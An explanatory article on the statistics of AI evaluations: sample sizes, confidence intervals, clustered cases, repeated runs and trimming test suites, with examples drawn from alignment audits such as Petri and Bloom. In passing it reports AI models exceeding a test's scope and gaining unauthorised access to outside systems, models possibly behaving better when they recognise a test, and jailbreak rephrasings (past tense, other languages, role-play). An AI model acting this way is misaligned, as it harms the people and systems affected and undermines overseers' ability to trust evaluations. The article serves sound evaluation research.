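# How many test cases an AI evaluation needs, and what is lost when a test suite is cut

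## What a test suite measures and what counts as enough

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, such as mathematics or programming, or how it behaves, such as whether it deceives users or helps with an attack. The evaluator gives the model a set of questions, tasks or simulated situations, scores the results, and draws a general conclusion about the model. The model will later meet far more situations than anyone can test, so the evaluator has to decide how many cases to run and which ones. Evaluators who already have a large collection of cases have to decide how much of it they can leave out.

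Petri is an open-source tool for testing how models behave in awkward situations, released by the AI company Anthropic in October 2025. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used it in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that an independent non-profit now develops it. Each test starts from a short written brief. According to Anthropic, an auditor model turns the brief into a simulated conversation by sending messages to the model under test, creating tools for it and simulating the tools' output. The auditor can also roll the conversation back to try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each worked through 181 briefs, producing 362 transcripts per tested model. Three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per tested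 model.

A *test case* is one question, task or scenario that a model faces and an evaluator scores. (*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses "instance" for the same thing.) A *suite* is a collection of cases, and the *full suite* is the collection before any cases are removed. A *run* is one attempt by a model at one case. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs of the same case can end differently. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs, so an evaluator who stopped after one run would most likely have seen nothing wrong.

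A test suite can have more runs or scores than cases. Petri's 1,086 scores come from 181 scenarios, and having a third judge score the same transcript adds no information about situations the suite lacks. Ideally, evaluators would know the *behaviour distribution*, meaning how often the model shows each kind of behaviour across all the situations of interest.

### Four questions, four answers

Are 181 scenarios enough? That depends on what the evaluator wants to find out.

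If the aim is a score, such as how often a model deceives users in a certain kind of scenario, the number of cases mainly determines how precise the score is. A couple of hundred cases may be enough if an error of several percentage points is acceptable.

Deciding which of two models is better usually takes more test cases than checking one model for failures, because the gap between two scores can be much smaller than either score. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the numbers for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model produces harmful output on 1 percent of prompts, 520 prompts have about a 99.5 percent chance of exposing at least one case. If a second model has half that harm rate, the same 520 prompts have only a 22.6 percent chance of detecting the improvement, and an 80 percent chance would take about 3,679 prompts for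 each model.

Finding out whether a rare behaviour exists is even harder. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of one in a thousand would produce no harmful output on AdvBench 59.4 percent of the time. Some behaviours are far rarer than that, or appear only under unusual conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a useful rate, since only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to justify a closer check. Choosing the right situations mattered at least as much as the number of transcripts, because all four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left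 the model online while its instructions described a simulation.

The remaining question is which kinds of failure occur, and for this the number of cases can be almost irrelevant. Petri 2.0 added 70 scenarios to the earlier 111, and its new subjects included collusion between AI agents and conflicts between professional duty and ethics. If none of the old scenarios gave the model another agent to collude with, an evaluator could have run each one a thousand times and learned little about collusion. For this purpose, "enough" refers to *coverage*, the share of the relevant situations or kinds of failure that the suite contains.

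### Sampling error and bias

A test result can differ from the truth for two reasons. *Sampling error* comes from which cases the evaluator happened to try. *Bias* is error in a consistent direction, and adding more cases does not remove it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies a standard statistical method for measuring sampling error to language models. Miller treats the questions in a suite as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the sample's score and the population's score. For answers that are either right or wrong, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The *95 percent confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the sample's score to 1.96 above it. If evaluators drew many samples and computed an interval from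 each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the population's score.

If a model answers 200 of 400 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5/400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 45 to 55 percent. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent, so ten paraphrases of one question do not count as ten questions.

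More questions would narrow that interval, but they would not correct a bias. One likely source of bias is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In Anthropic's latest figures, 43 percent of the automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. A score of 6 means that evidence from inside the model connects the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objected that the company had published little or nothing on how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, running ten times as many scenarios would produce a narrower interval around a misconduct rate that is too low.

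Trying to remove a bias can also shift the result in unintended ways. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios to make them more realistic and added a filter against implausible moves by the auditor. Together, the two changes cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 percent. Several models also appeared to behave better, taking less unprompted initiative than before, although the models themselves had not changed. After reading the transcripts, the developers thought this was probably because the edits had surrounded the opportunities for misbehaviour with mundane content, and some models had missed or ignored them.

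### The fixed suite and the wider population

The interval of 45 to 55 percent is for the model's accuracy on all questions of a certain kind. Sometimes the evaluator only wants the model's score on these particular 400 questions. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of guidance on evaluation statistics from the US standards agency NIST, uses *benchmark accuracy* for performance on the questions in the suite and *generalized accuracy* for performance across the broader set of similar questions.

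Running every case settles the first almost completely. No doubt remains about which cases the evaluator might have missed, only about how the model would answer the same cases on another day, and repeated runs shrink that too. For the second target, the full suite is itself a sample. Miller's formula separates the two sources of error. The variance of the score is (V + W/K)/n, where V measures how much difficulty varies from question to question, W measures how much the model's answers to a single question vary from run to run, and K is the number of runs per question. In Miller's illustration, difficulty spreads evenly from questions the model never gets right to questions it always gets right, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Applied to the 400 questions, that gives these standard errors:

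| Target | 1 run per question | 10 runs per question | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on these 400 questions | 2.0 points | 0.6 points | 0 |
| Score on all similar questions | 2.5 points | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |

As the last column shows, past a certain point further runs make the suite score nearly certain but add almost no information about the population of similar questions. NIST tested 22 models on three suites. For one of them, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA-Diamond, its analysis shows wider intervals for the population than for the suite. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the suite while it remains unclear which is better on similar questions.

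The narrow target is enough for a developer checking whether this week's change broke anything. Most claims about safety need the broad one, where the statistics assume that the cases were drawn at random from a larger population. In Miller's account that population is hypothetical. Petri's developers produced its 181 scenarios by brainstorming, drafting, and discarding ideas that seemed redundant or unlikely to be informative, not by random sampling. Anthropic advises reading Petri's scores mainly as comparisons between models, because the absolute values depend on how many scenarios could bring out each behaviour, a mix it calls "largely arbitrary". A standard error computed from those scenarios is best read as a guess at how much the results would differ if the same people wrote more scenarios in the same way.

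For AI agents, the wider population can vary in its scaffolds as well as its questions. A *scaffold* is the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks using a coefficient between 0 and 1 that expresses how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences. The coefficient ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems (a model with its scaffold), but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models underneath. Some models do better with some scaffolds, and adding tasks averages out luck with tasks but not luck with scaffolds. Most of the nine benchmarks in the main leaderboard they used had only two scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimated that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the coefficient for models by at most 0.097. A suite can therefore have plenty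 of cases for choosing which product to deploy and still leave it very uncertain which model is better.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shrinking test suites, defines the goal as a partial evaluation that uses fewer resources and gives a result within a stated distance of the full-suite result. A cut can meet that goal and still remove every example of one kind of failure. Suppose a full suite has 1,000 scenarios. In 990 of them the model works alone, and it behaves well in 90 percent of those. In the other ten it works with other agents, and it misbehaves every time. The full-suite score is 89.1 percent. A reduced suite of 100 single-agent scenarios would score about 90 percent, less than a point away, so the cut would count as a success by the usual measure even though it removed every multi-agent failure. If half of the model's real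 work turns out to involve other agents, its actual rate of good behaviour is 45 percent. The full suite's headline score would have missed that too, but someone could have noticed the ten failures in its results.

### What an inference from tests requires

Kaur sets out three conditions for reasoning from test results to behaviour in use.

1. *Enough cases.* The sample must be large enough to tell a real effect from noise.
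2. *A representative distribution of inputs.* The test inputs must resemble what the model will meet in use.
3. *Generalisation beyond the test items.* Passing must reflect a lasting property of the model, and not a learned response to these particular prompts.

Only the first is a matter of numbers, and meeting it does not make up for failing the second. Kaur argues that if a harmful behaviour is confined to a type of request that users make constantly but the test suite almost never contains, a clean result on the suite puts no upper limit on the harm rate in use, whatever the sample size. Kaur also measured the textual similarity of AdvBench, a second attack suite called HarmBench, and 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another a little over three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the queries came from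 ordinary chat, which a suite of attacks is supposed to differ from. Kaur concedes this and notes that no large public collection of real attacks exists to compare against. The measurement does show that applying a clean AdvBench result to everyday traffic requires further argument.

The third condition fails when a model has learned to refuse particular wordings of a request. Kaur cites published attacks that succeed by putting a harmful request in the past tense, in another language, in code or inside a role-play. A handful of rephrased prompts might reveal this weakness, but five thousand more in the original phrasing would not. Rephrased versions of a request look like duplicates to anyone trimming a suite, but they are needed to test whether the model still behaves well when the wording changes.

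### Why evaluators cut suites anyway

Test suites are cut to save resources, and the model's own computation is only one of them. Ling and colleagues list model calls, calls to judge models, human review and elapsed time, and recommend that researchers report each separately, since a method that saves one may not save another. Scenario-based tests use up all four quickly. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's in-house procedure, the company runs 2,300 simulated investigations on each model, from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and scores the model on roughly 30 dimensions. Public leaderboards also limit how much they run. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which supplied much of the data for Hardy and colleagues, uses only some of the tasks in four of its nine benchmarks. Its version of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, has 50 tasks.

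Test suites often contain more cases than they need. Ling and colleagues report that for several widely used benchmarks, including the mathematics test GSM8K and the general-knowledge test MMLU, fewer than 20 percent of the items can give results close to those of the full set. They also conclude that no compression ratio is safe for all benchmarks. The number of cases an evaluator must keep depends on how large a difference matters, which task groups need covering and what error rate the evaluator can accept.

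## How many cases a score or failure rate needs

An evaluator who wants a single figure, such as the share of tasks a model completes or the share of scenarios in which it deceives a user, can work out the number of cases before running anything. Call the distance from the score to either end of its 95 percent confidence interval the *margin*, h. For results that are either pass or fail, h = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), and solving for the number of cases gives:

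n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h²

If the evaluator expects a pass rate of 80 percent and can accept a margin of 5 percentage points, then p(1 − p) is 0.16, h² is 0.0025, and n comes to 246 after rounding up. Here are the numbers for some other choices:

| Expected pass rate | ±5 points | ±2 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 2,401 | 9,604 |
| 80% or 20% | 246 | 1,537 | 6,147 |
| 90% or 10% | 139 | 865 | 3,458 |
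| 95% or 5% | 73 | 457 | 1,825 |

The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin of error. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and reducing it from 5 points to 1 point takes 25 times as many.

The formula requires a pass rate, which isn't known before the test is run. An earlier model's score on similar cases is a reasonable estimate, while 50 percent is the cautious choice because p(1 − p) is largest there. If cases earn partial credit, the variance of the scores replaces p(1 − p). For scores between 0 and 1, that variance is never larger than p(1 − p), so using the pass/fail formula may overestimate the number of cases needed but won't underestimate it. Miller notes that the technical report for Meta's Llama 3 models used the pass/fail formula even for fractional scores, which tends to make intervals wider than necessary.

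A margin in percentage points can mislead when the failure rate is low. Five points either way is informative for a failure rate of 20 percent but useless for a rate of 1 percent, where a relative margin makes more sense. An evaluator needs to see about 15 failures to know a low failure rate to within half its value, which follows from setting h to half of p in the formula. At a true rate of 1 percent, that takes 1,522 cases.

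### Margins for some existing suites

Many suites are too small for a margin of 5 points. Benchmarks for advanced skills often have only tens or hundreds of cases, because experts have to write and check them (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). Alignment suites are in the same range. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) used a tool to generate suites of 100 scenarios, with each suite built around one chosen behaviour. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) used 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours.

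| Suite | Cases | Margin at an 80% pass rate | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 15 | 20.2 points | 25.3 points |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning engineering) | 75 | 9.1 | 11.3 |
| One Bloom suite | 100 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 164 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| Petri 2.0 | 181 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | about 300 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
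| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 500 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| *Pressure Reveals Character* | 904 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| MATH (school competition problems) | 5,000 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

These margins are for the wider population of similar cases, and they assume that the cases are unrelated. They also apply only to a score over the whole suite, because a score for one part of it rests on fewer cases. FrontierMath divides its problems into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Petrova and Burden's 904 scenarios cover 37 behaviours, or about 24 scenarios each, which gives a margin of roughly 16 points for any one behaviour at an 80 percent pass rate. Reducing the margin to 5 points for every behaviour at that pass rate would take 9,102 unrelated scenarios, about ten times as many as the suite has.

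### Small samples and rates near 0 or 1

On the 15 AIME questions, the interval around a score of 80 percent runs from 60 to just over 100 percent, higher than any possible score. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (the "CLT" of Bowyer and colleagues' title), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. With few cases, or a true rate close to 0 or 1, the possible scores are lopsided around the true rate and the bell curve fits badly. The formula also computes the standard error from the observed score, so a lucky run of passes makes the score too high and the interval too narrow, and the interval has zero width whenever a model passes every case.

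Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with known pass rates to check how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 cases. With 100 cases, the standard 95 percent interval contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time, so it missed about one time in 13 instead of one in 20. It missed more often with fewer cases. Bootstrap intervals, which are based on how much the score varies when the observed results are resampled many times, also contained the true rate too rarely.

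There are three common replacements for a single pass or failure rate.

The *Wilson interval* contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from that possible true rate rather than the observed one. If p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96, the interval's centre is (p̂ + z²/2n)/(1 + z²/n), and it extends z/(1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) to either side.

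The *exact* or *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the binomial distribution directly. After k failures in n cases, its lower end is the failure rate at which k or more failures would happen 2.5 percent of the time. Its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would happen 2.5 percent of the time.

A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, then after k failures in n cases, the plausibility of each rate follows a Beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions, with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The interval is the middle 95 percent of that distribution.

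For two failures in 100 cases, the four methods give:

| Method | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.7% to 4.7% |
| Wilson | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| Exact | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.6% to 7.0% |

A developer whose limit is a 5 percent failure rate would pass this model using the normal approximation but withhold judgement using any of the other methods. The choice of method hardly matters when the pass rate is far from 0 or 100 percent. For 80 passes in 100, the normal interval runs from 72.2 to 87.8 percent and the Wilson interval from 71.1 to 86.7 percent.

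Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval, since the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. An evaluator who would rather overstate the uncertainty than understate it might still choose the exact interval. Bowyer and colleagues decline to give a number of cases above which the normal approximation becomes safe, because that depends on the true rate and on how the cases relate to each other. Miller considers the normal formula adequate for suites with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree for suites of thousands. For a single pass rate, the disagreement matters little, because the Wilson interval takes one line of code and does no worse than the normal formula on large suites.

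The planning formula has the same weakness. It gives a sample size of only 73 cases for measuring a 5 percent failure rate to within 5 points, and 73 cases would produce about four failures. For four failures in 73 cases, the Wilson interval is 2.2 to 13.3 percent, so its upper end is nearly 8 points above the observed rate. When so few failures are expected, it is better to try a few plausible results in the Wilson formula before choosing n.

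### Related cases

A small-sample correction usually moves the ends of a confidence interval by a percentage point or two, but treating related test cases as independent can make the interval several times too narrow.

Cases are related when they share something that makes a model likely to pass or fail them together. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, translated suites repeat one problem in many languages, and generated suites contain many variants of one scenario. Statisticians call such a group a *cluster*. Miller recommended that evaluators of language models use the *clustered standard error*, a technique from the social sciences, and later work on evaluation statistics generally starts from that proposal. The formula adds a term to the ordinary variance:

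clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different cases i and j in the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows, whereas unrelated scores give products that roughly cancel.

Miller applied this to Anthropic models on three suites. The last column below converts each ratio into the number of independent questions that would give the same precision.

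| Suite | Questions | Clusters | Naive SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems, translated | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 2,890 |

An evaluator can't tell from a suite's format how much its clusters matter. DROP and RACE-H are both reading tests, but the correction for clustering is large for one and almost zero for the other.

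The clustered standard error can't be calculated until there are results, so for planning, survey statisticians use the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. If every cluster has m cases, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in results that lies between clusters. It is 0 if results within a cluster are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 if they are always the same. The formula holds because each case contributes its own variance, plus ρ times that variance for each of the m − 1 other cases in its cluster. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

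Suppose a suite has 100 scenarios, each written in 10 paraphrases, and results within a scenario have a correlation of ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 cases give as much information as about 182 independent ones. Two paraphrases per scenario would give as much as 133, and adding more paraphrases could never raise the total above 200, the number of scenarios divided by ρ.

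For a clustered suite, the evaluator multiplies the n from the first formula by the design effect. A margin of 5 points at an 80 percent pass rate requires 246 unrelated cases. If each scenario has five variants and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the same margin requires 738 cases built from 148 scenarios. The evaluator writes 98 fewer scenarios than with unrelated cases but runs three times as many cases.

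In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured ρ for two suites and found very different values. GSM-Symbolic consists of templates for school mathematics problems, each with many versions that differ in details such as names and numbers. For one small mathematics model, ρ was about 0.74. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software repositories, and for a typical coding system ρ was about 0.035.

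Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems, varying only the number of templates behind them. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions of each. The ratio between the two, 3.4, is larger than the 2.8 that the design effect predicts, because the 100-template samples used up much of a limited pool and were therefore unusually precise. An interval that treated the problems as independent had nearly the same width in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the right score only 51 percent of the time. The loss of precision was smaller on SWE-bench, where forty tasks from two repositories gave about the same precision as 26 tasks drawn at random. Picking repositories with equal probability also lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, because the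 repositories differ in size and difficulty.

When a suite has very few clusters, its results alone aren't enough to estimate the uncertainty in a score. Resampling whole repositories produced intervals that contained the right score 53 percent of the time with two repositories and never with one, since there was no other repository to draw. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered standard errors also gave unreliable intervals on small samples, and only a Bayesian model with a separate pass rate for each cluster kept its stated accuracy. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other models' results on the same suite, or from a pilot with at least 15 sources. On the concentrated sets of mathematics problems, widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect then made it contain the right score between 93 and 98 percent of the time. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier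 systems were nearly as good for planning as results from ten. The method predicts better for a typical system than for any particular one, because ρ depends on both the model and the suite.

These corrections are still far from routine. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 percent too small.

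### Repeated runs

Running the same case twice is the extreme form of clustering, because the two versions are identical. A score's variance is (V + W/K)/n, where V is the variance between cases, W is the variance between runs of the same case, K is the number of runs per case, and n is the number of cases. Raising K shrinks only the part of the score's variance that comes from differences between runs.

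Suppose the evaluator can do T runs in total and has as many cases as needed. Then n = T/K, and the variance becomes (KV + W)/T, which increases with K, so one run per case is best. With Miller's illustrative values of V = 1/12 and W = 1/6, 400 runs give a standard error of 2.5 points on 400 cases with one run each, 3.5 points on 100 cases with four runs each, and 5 points on 40 cases with ten runs each.

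*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeats help, using 16 models, 99 recent programming problems, two prompts and five runs of each combination. On average, models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80 percent of the problems, so there was little variation for repeats to average out. Unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by at most 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent for the most variable one. Treating all 495 runs (five on each of the 99 problems) as independent results made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for new problems. For the fixed set of 99 problems, the same intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been, because lasting differences in difficulty between problems were counted as noise.

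New cases are rarely free, though. Let c be the cost of writing and checking a case, and g the cost of running it once. A budget B buys n = B/(c + Kg) cases, and the variance becomes (V + W/K)(c + Kg)/B. Multiplying this out leaves two terms that change with K: VgK, which grows, and Wc/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, so the best number of runs per case is:

K = √(Wc/(Vg))

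For their programming problems, Zhou and colleagues put W/V at 0.28. At that ratio, repeats become worthwhile once a case costs more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs per case is the best choice when a case costs as much as 88 runs. An error in the assumed cost has little effect. Staying at five runs widens the interval by 1.3 percent if cases cost ten times as much as assumed, and by 9 percent if they cost a tenth as much. These figures come from one benchmark at a fairly low *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At higher temperatures, W would probably be larger and repeats more useful.

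The cost of writing a case is also spread over every model tested on it. If a suite will test 20 models, a case that costs as much to write as 88 runs adds the cost of only 4.4 runs per model, and the best number of repeats drops from five to one. The same formula works for paraphrases if (1 − ρ)/ρ replaces W/V and g is the cost of making and running one more paraphrase. At ρ = 0.5, it gives five paraphrases only if a new scenario costs 25 times as much as another paraphrase.

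Sometimes no more cases are available. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examines how to divide a fixed number of calls among questions, prompt wordings, and repeats. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance. The best plan was to use calls on new questions until they ran out, then on new prompt wordings, with plain repeats as the lowest priority.

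An evaluator can also decide how often to repeat each case while the test is running. In the scenarios that Gupta and colleagues ran five times each, scores were steady when the behaviour appeared nearly always or almost never, and varied a great deal in between, which is where repeats are useful. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that keeps sampling only where the uncertainty is still high. In an evaluation with 200 cases and ten planned runs of each, it removed 57 to 97 percent of the runs without changing the overall conclusions. It samples more cautiously when a success rate is close to zero. A suite that already runs each case only once has less to gain, because these reductions are measured against ten runs per case. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, instead measure how often repeated runs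 of a task disagree, and tighten their bound on the error when disagreement is rare. With 1,100 outputs for each model configuration on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, their intervals were a median of 30.6 percent narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the noise, though it may seem to take less computation. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true/false questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it either always passes or always fails each question. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The test would also measure the model at different settings from those people use.

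### When the verdict on each case matters

All of this applies to the average over a suite. More repeats of each case are worth running when the evaluator needs the right verdict on every case, for example to list which harmful requests a model will answer.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Larsen then asked how often a few runs would give the same label as the majority of all 20. For Llama 3.1 8B:

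| Runs per request | Requests with the same label as the 20-run majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |

Agreement depends strongly on temperature. One run agreed with the majority of five for 98.7 percent of requests at temperature zero and 90.3 percent at temperature 1.0. These figures are somewhat inflated because the run is one of the five that determine the majority.

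Larsen concludes that single-run safety tests are unreliable and recommends at least three runs per request. This holds for verdicts on individual requests but not for an overall refusal rate, because one run per request gives the right rate on average. Some requests that the model usually refuses will get through by chance, while some that it usually answers will be refused. If three times as many runs are possible, it is better to test three times as many different requests, if they exist, than to run each request three times.

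A majority label can also be the wrong measure for safety. A model that refuses a request 18 times out of 20 gets the label "refusal", but a persistent user would get an answer after about ten attempts. Across the four models, Larsen found 454 model-request pairs with at least one full compliance, and in the median pair a user would need only two attempts to get one. The share of runs that fail is more informative for safety than the majority label, but estimating it for a single request takes many more than three runs.

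Some of the variation between runs comes from the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to 154 of the requests at temperature zero, but the judge labelled nine of those sets inconsistently. The noise is greater when human opinion is part of the standard. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that for many common metrics, even five to ten responses per item from each model and each team of human raters are too few for reliable significance tests (*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*).

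### How designers of alignment suites choose their numbers

The size of an alignment suite is usually the number of behaviours × scenarios per behaviour × variants per scenario × runs per variant. Only the first two factors add new situations. The sizes of the best-known suites seem to depend more on the test's purpose and on what their makers could write, review and afford than on a target margin of error.

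Petri has 181 scenarios, one variant of each, and one run per auditor model. Anthropic's stated reason for adding scenarios is that a larger and more varied library makes an audit more likely to find a failure nobody has seen before. Running many different scenarios with few repeats suits that purpose, but it gives a weak estimate of any single failure rate, because only some of the scenarios give the model an opportunity for any particular behaviour. If 20 of them could tempt a model to deceive its user and it does so in five, the Wilson interval for the deception rate runs from 11 to 47 percent. The total of 1,086 scores doesn't help much, because there are six per scenario. If scores from the same scenario had a correlation of ρ = 0.5, all 1,086 would be worth about 310 independent ones.

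Time and API spending also limit the number of cases. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version of Petri, lists more than 170 built-in scenarios of up to 30 turns each and 38 dimensions for the judge to score. It says a full audit typically takes a few hours and requires a "non-trivial API spend", and suggests starting with a handful of scenarios.

Gupta and colleagues describe a workflow in which a researcher finds a behaviour with Petri and then uses Bloom to measure how often it occurs. They measured four behaviours in 16 models, with three suites of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in total. If the 300 conversations for one combination were independent, the margin around a rate of 10 percent would be about 3.4 points. Because Bloom can write new scenarios each time, the spread between the three suites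 shows how much the results depend on which scenarios it generated. The spread can't reveal the effect of scenarios the generating model never produces, since the same model wrote all three suites. In a separate test on political bias, switching to a different generating model or turning on web search made the questions largely neutral, and the number of questions did not cause the change.

To cover a broad range of behaviours, Petrova and Burden began with a list of 37 drawn from reported incidents, the experience of people who attack models to find their weaknesses, and the research literature. They generated scenarios with Bloom, explored with Petri, wrote others by hand, and had people review every machine-generated scenario for realism, difficulty and fit. The categories range from 75 scenarios for robustness to 239 for non-manipulation, which they attribute to the variety of manipulative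 tactics a model has to avoid. All 24 models received the same score in 27 of the 904 scenarios, so those 27 don't help rank these models, although they could still distinguish a worse model. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the scenarios are all in English, reflect mostly Western norms, and may miss failures that appear only in real use or that only a specialist would recognise.

Kaplan gives the clearest account of how large a change a given number of questions can detect. The evaluation tests whether further training has changed a model's tendencies, such as its willingness to let its operator stop or modify it. For each of two tendencies, Kaplan wrote 30 questions, had another model paraphrase each one six ways, and ran every paraphrase twice, for 360 answers. The analysis treats only the 30 questions as independent. The smallest detectable change was around 3 points when a model gave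 the aligned answer about 95 percent of the time, and about 6.5 to 11 points for models with less uniform answers. For those models, Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point change would take 50 to 140 questions. The judge accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the noise, so adding questions would help far more than improving the judge.

Automatic generation makes it easy to mistake variants for new scenarios. Bloom's diversity setting explicitly controls what share of a suite's scenarios are distinct. At 0.2, a suite of 50 has ten distinct scenarios and four variants of each. If the versions of a scenario are as alike as those of a GSM-Symbolic template (ρ = 0.74), the 50 conversations give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Gupta and colleagues found that when a model read the whole suite and rated its diversity, the ratings closely followed the setting.

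The harder case is a generator that is asked for 50 different scenarios and writes the same dilemma several times with different names and jobs. Text matching won't catch much of this. Larsen removed requests whose wording was at least 90 percent similar, which finds near-copies but not two stories about an assistant who discovers the same fraud in a bank and in a hospital. The evaluator can instead group scenarios by the underlying dilemma, run a few models on them, and estimate ρ from the results. The grouping should be done within one behaviour and one level of difficulty, because similar difficulty can itself raise ρ. Qiu grouped the problems of another mathematics suite, MATH-500, by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40, even though the problems shared no source.

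## How many cases a comparison between two models needs

Most evaluations compare models, such as a new version against the old one. Suppose one model passes 81 percent of 500 cases and another passes 79 percent. Each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the two confidence intervals overlap, but that doesn't show whether the difference is real.

The *significance level* of a statistical test, usually 5 percent, limits how often the test finds a difference between equally good models. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size, and evaluators usually aim for 80 percent. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest difference a suite can detect with that power.

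### Only the disagreements count

Suppose both models attempt the same 1,000 cases. Both pass 750 and both fail 150. Model A alone passes 60, and model B alone passes 40. A scores 81 percent and B scores 79 percent, and the whole 2-point gap comes from the 100 cases on which they disagree. The other 900 add the same number of passes to both models, and this would be true however many of them there were.

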